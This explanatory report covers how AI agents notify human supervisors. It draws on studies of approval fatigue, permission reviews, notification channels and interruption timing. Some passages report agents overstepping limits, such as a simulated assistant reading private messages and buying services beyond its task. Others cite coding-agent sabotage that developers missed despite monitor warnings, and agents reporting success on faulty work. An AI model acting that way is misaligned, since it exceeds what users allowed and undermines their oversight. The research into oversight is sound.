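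The monitors that Drew and colleagues studied gave one, two or three beeps depending on how serious the event would be, so a false alarm for a stopped heart sounded exactly like a real one. A *likelihood alarm* shows how probable the event is, for example with a yellow light for "possible" and a red one for "likely".

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms, which used either colours or synthetic speech to show how likely a problem was. The alarms helped people divide their attention between a tracking task and monitoring a set of numbers, and did not necessarily add to their load. In 2014, Wiczorek and Manzey compared likelihood alarms with ordinary on/off alarms. People trusted the likelihood alarms more, complied with them more, and did better on both the alarm task and the other task. When people could check the alarms against the underlying data, they did worse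 on the other task with ordinary alarms, but not with likelihood alarms.

Anthropic's two checks could supply the levels for such an alarm. The table covers 100,000 actions, of which 1 in 1,000 is again assumed to be harmful.

| Result | Flags | Harmful actions among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fast filter flags the action | About 8,100 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Both checks flag the action | About 480 | 83 | 17% |

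The agent could put the first group in a list and use a vibration only for the second. It shouldn't call the second group "likely", because five in six would still be false. "Worth checking" would be more accurate, and a supervisor who expects most of these flags to be false has less reason to lose trust when they are.

Likelihood is also separate from urgency. A change of bank details may have an innocent explanation nine times out of ten and still need an answer within two minutes. If a faster vibration could mean either "more urgent" or "more likely", the supervisor would have to guess which. Showing urgency in the vibration and likelihood in the text would be safer.

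### Approving what AI agents do

Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command, change a file or send a message. *Approval fatigue* is when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

That rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because if 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. A better test is whether people refuse a request they should refuse. Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, in which the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

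The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it allowed, the testers had stopped six, so human review would have added very little. Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were also in a test environment, where a mistake would not harm them, so people protecting their own files might do better.

Developers say they check some permission requests more carefully than others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time, but 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee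 said that approving everything by hand defeats the purpose of a fast agent if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found similar shortcuts among 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one company. The developers rarely watched an agent work. Afterwards, they often checked its plan instead of its actions, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed its output for anything odd. Some also trusted the agent more in areas they didn't know, where they were least able to notice a mistake.

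Others stop requiring approval altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems between agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

People don't necessarily review requests more carefully when they get fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of this overreach. Others first set rules for four kinds of action, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but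 they blocked only 39.6%.

Most of the rules required the assistant to ask, and people with rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group without rules. They may have assumed that their rules had already removed anything objectionable. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so rarity can't explain these approvals. Some people may have welcomed the extra help, since 88% of those without rules let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

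### Do agents push people out of oversight?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They say an agent produces more plans, actions and explanations than its user can read, so the user starts approving by habit. Over time, the user does less of the work and loses the skill and awareness needed to notice mistakes. They add that this could become a feedback loop, because developers train AI systems on human feedback. If careless approvals count as good feedback, later agents could learn to repeat actions that nobody properly checked.

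Good evidence supports the first step, including the fall from 17% to 5% within a session in Anthropic's test. Research on other kinds of automation makes the loss of skill plausible, but it takes longer to develop and is harder to measure. The training loop is a hypothesis.

People may also be moving their oversight to other points in the work. The developers in Dhanorkar's study put effort into instructions and plans before the agent started. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent run longer without approving each step but interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interruptions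 as modest. Reviewing plans is a sensible use of limited attention, but it doesn't protect against an agent that departs from the plan when nobody is watching.

### Can a different channel help?

Moving an alert from sight to touch doesn't change how often it is wrong, and most of the time lost to a false flag is lost after the supervisor has noticed it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people took a median of 33 seconds to judge a request that came with an explanation of its consequences. At that rate, a supervisor with 54 flags for every real one would spend about 30 minutes to find each harmful action. If a directional buzz saved 1.5 seconds per flag, as it did for Hancock's cadets, the total would fall by about 80 seconds. Adding Anthropic's second check would leave about six flags for every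 real one, which would take about three minutes to judge.

Hospitals have moved many alarms to quieter channels. About 85% of the alarms that Drew and colleagues recorded were silent messages on a screen, but the other 15% still came to 187 audible alarms per bed per day. They point out that nurses also notice the silent messages and have to decide whether to respond. In the Dutch unit, nurses carried a device in their pocket that alerted them, but most critical alarms still did not lead to a visit. Neither study compared channels, so this is weak evidence about whether changing the channel helps. A stronger test would send the same alarms by loudspeaker on some wards and by wristband on others, then compare how often nurses missed a patient who needed help.

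The best evidence for changing the sensory channel comes from GM's cars, whose drivers left vibrating lane-departure warnings on more of the time than beeping ones. A warning that stays on can still work when the danger is real. The tank experiments are less encouraging. With perfect cues, 65% of students relied mainly on the belt and 15% on the screen. With unreliable cues, 41% relied mainly on the belt and 36% on the screen. These were different students, so the unreliable cues may not explain the difference.

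If an agent moves ignored flags to a more noticeable channel, such as the wristband, the supervisor may learn to ignore that channel too. The agent would then have no good way to alert the supervisor to the changed bank details.

Changing what the request contains has had larger effects. Hossain and colleagues had 80 people approve or refuse an agent's actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. People approved 55.0% of the harmful actions with an ordinary request, and 24.2% when the request also showed the user's original instruction, the relevant history and the combined effect of the action. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate actions, 85.8% instead of 91.7%, and took about twice as long. Most of the improvement came from the added information, since a plain log of the same facts reduced harmful approvals to 32.5%. The further benefit of organising the facts was uncertain.

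Another option is to send doubtful actions back to the agent before alerting the supervisor. When Anthropic's automated check blocks an action, Claude Code looks for a safer way to do the task. It returns to asking for manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so most false flags make the agent try again without interrupting the supervisor. The payments agent could hold the transfer and compare the new bank details with the supplier's recent invoices before it buzzes anyone.

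## What do studies of AI agents show so far?

Most of the evidence on sight, sound and touch comes from cockpits, cars and hospitals. Experiments with AI agents are newer and tend to compare whole interfaces instead of single channels. They mostly test visual signals, and most notifications in Claude Code and Warp, two current products for programmers, are also visual.

### How two current products notify people

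When Claude Code finishes a task or stops to ask for permission, it sends a desktop notification by default in only three terminal programs, according to Anthropic's *Configure your terminal for Claude Code*. In others, users have to turn on the terminal's bell or add a *hook*, a setting that plays a sound or runs another program when Claude needs attention.

A notification can also arrive in an unexpected form or not at all. In Apple's Terminal, an optional setup routine replaces the audible bell with a flash of the screen. In tmux, a program for running several sessions in one window, desktop notifications don't get through until the user changes a setting. Anthropic suggests testing a hook by asking Claude to do something that needs permission and then switching to another window. This check is sensible because an agent whose notifications don't work looks the same as one that is still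 busy.

Warp is a terminal program that can run several coding agents, including Claude Code. Warp's *Agent Notifications* describes three types of notification. *Complete* means the agent finished its task, *request* means it can't continue without an answer, and *error* means something went wrong.

If the user is looking at another tab, a small box appears in the corner of the window for a few seconds. At most two boxes appear at once, and a third replaces the oldest. If the payments agent asked about the changed bank details and two other agents finished immediately afterwards, their boxes would push the question off the screen. The question would remain in a list the supervisor can open, and the payments agent's tab would show a badge. The list has filters for unread items and errors but none for requests, which are the items holding up an agent.

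When one agent directs others, Warp leaves the subordinate agents out of the boxes and the list to avoid clutter. If a subordinate agent needs approval, the user has to notice a change in a status bar or in the directing agent's transcript.

Warp's categories show what happened but not how long the answer can wait, so the question about dollars or euros and the payment going out in two minutes would both be requests. Neither guide includes a tactile signal, although a Claude Code hook could trigger one by running a suitable program.

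### Does a status display help people catch errors?

Chang and colleagues tested Sidekick, their system for following an agent's progress, with 30 people. Participants added and subtracted two-digit numbers while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The agent filled three columns of 16 scores, with two deliberate errors in each column. Participants gained 3 points for each correct score in the spreadsheet and lost 12 for each wrong one. They gained 1 point for each correct arithmetic answer and lost 1 for each wrong one.

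Each participant tried three ways of following the agent, in eight-minute sessions. The first was an ordinary chat window behind the arithmetic page. The second added a small display that stayed in view, never changed colour and summarised the agent's progress in text.

Sidekick's display also showed a screenshot, and its colour did change. It was green while the work went smoothly, yellow after more than three failed actions in a row, orange after more than six, and red after more than eight, when Sidekick paused the agent. When people returned to the spreadsheet, Sidekick replayed the agent's actions with spoken commentary. While they watched the agent work, they heard its reasoning and saw its clicks marked on the screen.

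| | Chat | Text display | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left in the spreadsheet | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Spreadsheet score | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Total score | 148.3 | 138.9 | 162.6 |
| Switches between tasks | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |

People left reliably fewer errors with Sidekick than with the text display or chat, and they didn't switch tasks more often or report a higher workload. Their total score was reliably higher than with the text display, but the gain over chat was only marginally significant (*p* = .079). People who did both tasks without an agent scored about 115.

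Nearly all of Sidekick's advantage over chat on the spreadsheet came from catching errors. Correcting an error turned a loss of 12 points into a gain of 3, so 1.2 fewer errors were worth 18 of the 19.5 extra points. A smaller penalty would have made Sidekick look less useful. Chang and colleagues chose 12 points because people in pilot tests overlooked errors when the penalty was lower.

Arithmetic scores did not differ reliably between the three versions (*p* = .222). Subtracting the spreadsheet scores from the totals suggests averages of about 69 with chat, 70 with the text display and 64 with Sidekick. The five-point drop from chat to Sidekick could easily be chance, but the experiment doesn't rule out that Sidekick slightly worsens performance on the ongoing task. One participant preferred the plain chat and complained that Sidekick had too much going on.

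The text display was the only version that did not reliably improve on working without an agent. Participants said reading it took extra effort, and one found it impossible to read while calculating. Another said the unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine".

A patch of colour beside someone's work looks like a status light, so they may assume it will change if something goes wrong. Meyer called this reliance, but here the signal could never give a warning. This explanation is based on participants' comments, because how often they switched to check the agent did not differ reliably. Still, a supervisor could make the same mistake with an icon that stays green because the agent has lost its connection. Showing the time of the last update would make that failure easier to spot.

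### Which features made the difference?

Sidekick differed from the text display in several ways at once, including its changing colours, screenshots, automatic pause, replay and speech. The results therefore can't show whether sight or sound caused the improvement, or whether either would have worked alone.

Participants gave the colours much of the credit, and 21 said they made the agent's state clear. Nineteen also praised the text summaries, which the less successful display had too. But the colours may not have revealed many of the planted errors. The display turned yellow only after more than three failed actions in a row, while the planted errors were two wrong scores in a column of 16. People may have found some of these errors in the replay or the spreadsheet.

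Some participants found the changing colours distracting and suggested brief sounds instead, while others thought the spoken summaries were unnecessary when they were already watching the agent. Testing the colours, summaries and automatic pauses separately would show which of them people need.

For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who run coding agents in parallel, most often three at a time. The developers monitored their agents by watching for a spinner to stop or clicking from window to window. They often missed an update when they looked away from an agent, even briefly. They most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response.

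ParallelPilot adds a dashboard with a card for each task. A card is blue while the agent is working and green when the agent reports that it has finished. If the agent needs an answer, the card blinks yellow and shows the question. Sixteen other developers used ParallelPilot for one small software project and worked without it on another. Each project had six tickets (short coding tasks) and a 20-minute limit.

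| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Rating for noticing that an agent had finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Rating for mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Rating for feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

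Developers finished tickets 63% faster with ParallelPilot. All the differences in the table are statistically reliable except the one for feeling in control.

The improvement can't be attributed to the dashboard alone, because ParallelPilot also logs each agent's work and has a planning tool that identifies which tasks can run at the same time. Planning took 27% of the developers' time without ParallelPilot and 25% with it, so both planning and monitoring became shorter. The figures for noticing are ratings, so they don't measure how long agents waited for answers.

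Long and colleagues counted a ticket as finished if the code contained the change, and developers didn't have to review the code, so some of the extra tickets could have contained mistakes. Developers also felt no more successful at redirecting the agents. A blinking card can show that an agent needs help, but the developer still has to understand the work well enough to help.

Like Sidekick's colours, the blinking card works only if it is in view. Long and colleagues explain the design with the example of a fictional developer who notices the card just as she gets up to leave her desk. A few seconds later she would have missed it, but she could still have felt a vibration on her wrist.

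### When is a signal unwelcome?

Waits for an agent are sometimes too short for people to become absorbed in something else. Pu and colleagues had 16 people use agents to build small web applications or make video clips, and half of the waits were shorter than about 75 seconds. People left the agent's page in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of their waiting time on other browser tabs. Several disliked having to leave their side task again if the agent stalled or needed an answer.

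Pu and colleagues tried to make it more useful to stay on the page during waits. Their tool, Sidecar, is a chat panel beside the main conversation. It lists decisions the agent has made without being asked and suggests ideas to explore. With Sidecar, people left the page in only 7 of 63 waits and spent 13% of the time on other tabs. They felt their attention was less fragmented, but their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale. Five participants mentioned the tool's novelty, so the effect may fade.

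People who stay on the page can see the agent finish and hardly need an alert. Watching the page is practical with one agent and a wait of a minute or so, but not for a supervisor who is also working on a contract and taking a call while four agents run.

Sidecar originally showed suggestions as cards that appeared during a wait and then disappeared. Pu and colleagues dropped that design because the cards immediately grabbed people's attention. In their earlier interviews, people had wanted help that was easy to ignore, and one predicted that anything more prominent would immediately provoke the reaction "don't tell me what to do."

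In the final version, the panel stays in place, only its text changes, and no new suggestions appear while the user is typing to the agent. People opened 45 of the 112 suggestions and dismissed only five, so the rest seem to have been easy to ignore. But many people paid more attention to the panel than to the agent's code, which suggests that changing text can still be distracting.

The dislike of pop-ups is good evidence about routine flags but weak evidence about urgent ones, because Sidecar's suggestions were unsolicited ideas. Someone who resents a pop-up about colour schemes may still welcome one about a payment to the wrong account.

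Pu and colleagues also tried using a language model to predict how long each wait would last. They gave up because the predictions were not accurate enough and tended to overestimate the wait. An agent that tries to give early notice of a question could have the same problem.

Another way to reduce unwanted signals is to leave out those that tell people what they already know. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, applied this idea to a display with eight readings for each of four delivery drones. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. At each step, the reward was:

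reward = −(sum of *w* × |actual value − value the supervisor believes|) − *H* × (number of highlights)

The first part is a penalty for everything the supervisor is wrong about. The weight *w* is larger for more important readings. For example, it is 100 for whether a rotor is working and 1 for the distance to the drone's destination. The second part is a fixed penalty *H* for each highlight, set to 500 in the test, because highlights use up attention.

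Suppose a rotor fails, so its value changes from 1 to 0, and the supervisor hasn't noticed. The penalty is 100 points for each step this continues, and 500 points for highlighting the rotor for one step. So the highlight is worthwhile, roughly, only if it makes the supervisor look more than five steps sooner. If the supervisor was about to look anyway, the software should leave the display unchanged.

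In one example, a drone's rotor recovered while the drone was in dangerously strong wind. The software highlighted the rotor, then removed the highlight after the simulated supervisor looked at the wind speed and then the rotor. A simple rule that highlights every critical reading for five seconds might have kept highlighting the wind speed after the supervisor had seen it. In other cases, the software probably should have highlighted a reading but didn't.

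No people took part in this test. A model of eye movements predicted where a supervisor would look, and in the simulation, one look was always enough to learn a reading. Real supervisors may look at a number without taking it in. Klößner and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and plan to test the method with real users. The method could in principle also choose between channels, but it would need a realistic penalty for using each one.

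### Does touch help people supervise machines?

Wang and colleagues at Cranfield University compared sight, touch and both together. Eighteen people monitored a simulated self-driving car surrounded by eight other cars, or a drone surrounded by 14 others at three heights. Up to three of the surrounding vehicles then closed in at almost the same time.

In the sight-only condition, people watched four camera views. In the touch-only condition, the screens were off, and a vest with 40 motors buzzed for one second to indicate the direction of each approaching vehicle. For drones, motors on the chest and abdomen also indicated height. Afterwards, people reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order.

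They also rated their awareness of the situation. The score adds their ratings of how well they understood the situation and how much attention they had available, then subtracts their ratings of how demanding it was.

| | Sight | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, cars | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Awareness, drones | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, cars | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drones | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

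The paper's text gives 23.7 for cars with both channels, but the ratings that make up the score add up to about 25.4, so the higher figure is probably right. Touch alone and touch combined with sight both gave reliably higher awareness scores than sight alone, with no reliable difference between the two. Only the combination reliably improved people's ratings of how well they understood the situation. Workload did not differ reliably between the channels.

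These scores measure how aware people felt, which may differ from how much they knew. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which this questionnaire correlated more closely with confidence than with accurate knowledge. They analysed the ratings but not the accuracy of people's reports about the approaching vehicles.

The comparison was also uneven because the simulation triggered the vest in the right place for each approaching vehicle, while people using the screens had to find the vehicles themselves. An arrow on the screen might have helped as much as the vest. A one-second sound also announced the hazard in every trial, so the vibrations never had to attract attention on their own.

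The most important limitation for interruptions is that participants had no task besides monitoring. The experiment therefore can't show whether a vibration would disturb someone who was reading a contract or following a call, or whether that person would notice it. It does support using touch to convey direction to someone who is already paying attention.

None of these studies compares sight, sound and touch as ways for an AI agent to deliver the same alert. A direct comparison would have an agent ask the same questions after an icon, a chime or a vibration, while people read in some sessions and talk in others. It would need to measure missed questions, the quality of the answers and mistakes in the ongoing task, as well as response times.

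### When the agent raises no flag

A supervisor can be alerted to a problem only if the agent, or software that monitors it, recognises the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when neither does. They had 36 people use a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, a fault made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

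People fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people went beyond the required checks of the code, but they often tested the wrong thing. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed this, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not have. People produced evidence of the fault in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

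A better channel would not have helped, because there was nothing to announce, and it could even do harm. An agent whose code passes its checks will report that it has finished, and Warp defines a "complete" notification to mean that the agent finished successfully. If one of the database agents attached the wrong addresses to customers and its checks passed, a more noticeable chime would only make the supervisor more likely to hear a false report of success. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that systems could instead show what the passing checks establish and which requirements remain untested.

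Even an explicit warning may not stop a supervisor from accepting an agent's harmful work. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. When a monitor warned developers about the malicious code, 56% still accepted it.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This resembles approval fatigue, since a success seems to make people look less closely at what comes next. The result is tentative because the 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people. Overall, people fixed about the same share of silent faults before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

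Feedback on people's own work may have had a larger effect. They fixed 28% of silent faults before seeing how their first three solutions had performed and 51% afterward, though practice could explain some of the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They were not typing for 62% of the time on the tasks where they fixed it, compared with 43% on the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An agent that treats a pause in typing as a sign that its supervisor is free could therefore interrupt them when they are checking most carefully.

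## How should an agent route urgent and routine flags?

When an agent needs a decision, it can interrupt the supervisor or leave the flag in a list until they next look. Interrupting makes sense only if an earlier answer is worth more than the disruption. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013; first presented in 1999) turns this comparison into a formula for deciding when a computer should announce new email. With a small addition, the formula can also help choose between sight, sound and touch.

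### Putting a price on an interruption

Horvitz and colleagues estimate how much each minute of delay in reading a message costs the user. They multiply that by the time the user would take to find the message without an alert, then subtract the expected cost of interrupting. If the result is positive, the computer should send the alert.

Suppose each minute's delay in answering the question about dollars or euros costs 10 cents, and the supervisor will check the list in 12 minutes anyway. An immediate answer saves at most $1.20. The loss from the payment comes all at once, when the bank sends the money. If the payment has a one-in-ten chance of going to a fraudster, the expected loss is $60 on a $600 payment and $300 on a $3,000 payment. The costs and probabilities in this and the following worked examples are invented.

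The original formula assumes that an alert informs the user as soon as the computer sends it. But people notice some channels more reliably than others, so the comparison needs another term:

value of a channel = (chance of noticing in time × chance the flag is real × loss avoided) − disruption

Leaving the flag in the list scores zero, because "loss avoided" means the loss avoided compared with waiting. The last three columns show each channel's value for the three flags.

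| Channel | Chance of noticing | Disruption | Currency question ($1.20) | $600 payment ($60) | $3,000 payment ($300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List only | – | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Badge on an icon | 0.50 | $1 | −0.40 | 29.00 | 149.00 |
| Wrist vibration | 0.95 | $3 | −1.86 | 54.00 | 282.00 |
| Speech | 0.98 | $10 | −8.82 | 48.80 | 284.00 |

The list is best for the currency question, vibration for the smaller payment and speech for the larger one. With these figures, a badge is best only when the expected loss is between $2 and about $4.40. Speech costs $7 more than vibration and is only three percentage points more likely to reach the supervisor, so it is better only when the expected loss is above about $233 (7 ÷ 0.03).

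That last threshold is sensitive to small errors. If people noticed 96% of vibrations instead of 95%, vibration would also be best for the larger payment. The choice between a list and a vibration is much less sensitive, which is reassuring because an agent will face that choice more often.

Disruption also depends on what the supervisor is doing. Horvitz and colleagues average the cost over the activities the supervisor might be doing. If speech costs $5 during reading and $30 during a call, and there is a 20% chance of a call, the average is $10, the figure in the table. If the agent knows the supervisor is on a call, the cost is $30, and speech is better than vibration only when the expected loss exceeds $900.

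Supervisors could set these costs themselves. *Coordinates* (2013) describes a system in which users put a dollar value on each level of interruption, and the software uses their calendar to calculate the expected cost of interrupting them. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey, cites findings that the same interruption at work bothers some people far more than others. One set of costs for a whole office would therefore suit many people badly.

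The formula can also show when to group flags. A badge for one currency question scores −40 cents, but a badge for three similar questions scores 80 cents (0.5 × $3.60 − $1) if the group is no more disruptive than a single question. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding up the values overstates the benefit when several messages are about the same thing.

### Four ways to deliver an interruption

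The formula doesn't determine who controls when the switch happens. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes four possibilities, using the example of a drone operator with eight software agents.

An *immediate* interruption requires the operator to stop and respond at once. In a *negotiated* interruption, the agent announces that it needs attention, and the operator decides whether and when to respond. A *mediated* interruption goes through another program, which sets its timing. *Scheduled* interruptions arrive only at set times, such as every 15 minutes.

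McFarlane compared the four methods in an experiment with 36 people, who played a game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. In each 4.5-minute trial, 80 short matching tasks also arrived, about one every 3.4 seconds. Each matching task covered the game, which kept running underneath.

In the negotiated version, a brief flash announced each task and people chose when to open it. The mediated version held tasks back while many jumpers were on the screen, unless too many tasks had built up. The scheduled version switched to the waiting tasks every 25 seconds. Where the table gives two methods, their results did not differ reliably.

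| Goal | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the game | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Accuracy in the matching tasks | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Finishing all the matching tasks | Immediate or mediated | Scheduled or negotiated |
| Doing the matching tasks promptly | Immediate | Scheduled or negotiated |
| Fewest switches between tasks | Scheduled | Immediate |
| People's preference | Negotiated or mediated | Immediate or scheduled |

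McFarlane recommends negotiated interruptions, or immediate ones when small differences in timing are critical. By that standard, the agent should use a negotiated interruption for the changed bank details. Two minutes is long enough for the supervisor to finish a sentence, so the agent can announce the problem without taking over the screen. The currency question could wait for a scheduled summary.

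About half the participants preferred negotiation, but nine ranked it third or last. People tended to play the game best with the method they preferred, which is a good reason to let supervisors choose. Supervisors should try the methods and then rank them rather than rate each one separately, because participants' 0-to-10 ratings were almost unrelated to their performance.

The results may not fully apply to an office, where interruptions are much rarer and a contract doesn't change while the supervisor looks away. All the versions used the same screen, so the experiment compared timing and control, not sensory channels.

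Another drawback of mediation, McFarlane notes, is that someone has to supervise the go-between that handles the interruptions. If the go-between held back the payment flag, the supervisor might not find out until the money had gone.

### Waiting for a breakpoint

A mediator needs some way to decide when to interrupt. Much of the research concerns *breakpoints*, the moments between two steps of a task. Bailey and Konstan (2006) compared interruptions during tasks with interruptions between them. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) summarises the results: interrupting people during a task made them take up to 27% longer, make up to twice as many errors and feel up to twice as anxious. These are the largest effects, so a typical interruption probably does less harm.

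Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, looked for the best moments to interrupt someone during a task. They had earlier measured people's pupils, which widen with mental effort, to find the easiest and hardest moments in three computer tasks. In document editing, the best moment to interrupt was after the last correction and before saving. The worst was after placing the cursor and before typing the change.

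Twelve people then did similar tasks while an experimenter interrupted them with a news article. They took 2.06 seconds to resume their task when interrupted at the best moments, 5.66 seconds at random moments and 6.69 seconds at the worst. The best moment was usually only a few seconds away from the others. People also reported less annoyance at the best moments, but those differences fell just short of statistical significance.

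Saving 3.6 seconds on each of 20 flags a day would save a supervisor little more than a minute. The better argument for waiting for breakpoints is that a supervisor who has finished a correction can't forget what they meant to change. The experiment measured only how quickly people resumed, not whether they made mistakes afterwards.

The experimenter in that study watched each person's screen and triggered the interruptions by hand. Oasis, a system Iqbal and Bailey built later, detects breakpoints automatically. It classifies them as coarse, such as switching from programming to a media player; medium, such as moving between two files; or fine, such as going from editing code to testing it. It can detect coarse breakpoints in any program but needs a plug-in to detect medium and fine ones.

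*Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) reports tests in which software detected breakpoints reasonably well but had trouble telling the three kinds apart. People found notifications at breakpoints less frustrating than immediate ones and reacted to them faster.

Waiting for a breakpoint is risky if one may not come in time. *Bounded deferral* solves this by holding an alert until the person is free or a deadline arrives, whichever comes first. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005) examined how long people would have to wait, using 4,803 busy spells from 113 of their colleagues at Microsoft. The colleagues had set the rules for what counted as busy. The spells lasted 43 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 52 seconds.

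Horvitz and colleagues suggest that the typical wait would be shorter than these figures, because an alert can arrive partway through a spell. But an alert is also more likely to arrive during a long spell than a short one. If alerts come at random busy moments, the average wait is:

(mean² + standard deviation²) ÷ (2 × mean) = (43² + 52²) ÷ 86 ≈ 53 seconds

That is still short enough for most flags. In the same paper, the researchers applied deferral to a week of two employees' email. A limit of four minutes would have cut alerts during busy spells from 20 to 4 for one employee and from 80 to none for the other. These are calculations from records, so they don't show how the employees would have felt about the delays.

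An agent that holds an urgent flag until the supervisor pauses needs a deadline that leaves the supervisor enough time to act. Suppose the bank will send a payment in 120 seconds. If the agent allows 60 seconds for the supervisor to check and stop the payment and 30 for a second alert, it can hold the first alert for no more than 30 seconds. The average wait for a pause is 53 seconds, so the pause will often come too late. The agent could reasonably send the alert immediately and let the supervisor choose when to turn to it.

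### Why people stay with a task after noticing a signal

A supervisor who feels a vibration may still keep reading. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, drew on 31 experiments to model how people choose between tasks they can't do at the same time. People stayed with their current task about 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 58% to 62%). Many of the experiments asked them to do two tasks equally often and in random order, which would have meant staying only half the time.

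In the model, four features of a waiting task make people more likely to switch to it: low difficulty, high priority, interest and salience (how strongly its signal attracts attention). Only difficulty has a well-supported figure. People chose the easier of two tasks 63% of the time. Wickens and colleagues estimate that an auditory interruption is 12% more salient than a visual one, but they give no figure for touch.

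Besides using a stronger signal, an agent may get an answer sooner by making the first step easier, for example by opening the message at the old and new bank details instead of at the agent's log. In one set of experiments that Wickens and colleagues cite, people favoured a salient, easy task over one they considered more interesting and more important. A supervisor with two flags might likewise answer the routine currency question first because it takes five seconds. Hiding routine flags while an urgent one is open would remove that temptation.

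The 60% figure can't predict how long a supervisor will keep reading. The model allows a new choice about every 0.7 seconds. If the chance of switching were 40% at every choice, 92% of people would leave their task within five choices, or 3.5 seconds, which is much too soon for someone absorbed in a contract. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of time spent on a task is still unclear.

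### A routing table

The table below suggests a first channel, a message format and a next step for four kinds of ongoing task. *Tested* means researchers compared the choice with an alternative during a similar task, though not with flags from an AI agent. *Inferred* means the choice follows from related evidence or the arguments above. A deputy is another person with the authority to decide.

| Ongoing task | Flag | First channel | Message format | If nobody acknowledges |
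|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading on a screen | Urgent | Wrist vibration (tested) | Text close to the document (tested) | Vibration with a chime, then a deputy (inferred) |
| Reading on a screen | Routine | Icon at the next breakpoint (timing tested, icon inferred) | Text in a list (inferred) | Add it to the next summary (inferred) |
| Voice call | Urgent | Wrist vibration (tested) | Short text (tested) | Vibration with a flash on the screen, then a deputy (inferred) |
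| Voice call | Routine | None until the call ends (inferred) | Text in a list (inferred) | Icon after the call (inferred) |
| Manual work | Urgent | Tone with vibration (tested) | Short speech (tested) | Repeat the speech, then a deputy (inferred) |
| Manual work | Routine | None until the person changes activity (inferred) | Text on a phone or screen (inferred) | Add it to the next summary (inferred) |
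| Away from the desk | Urgent | Phone vibration with a ringtone (inferred) | Text on the phone (inferred) | Phone call, then a deputy (inferred) |
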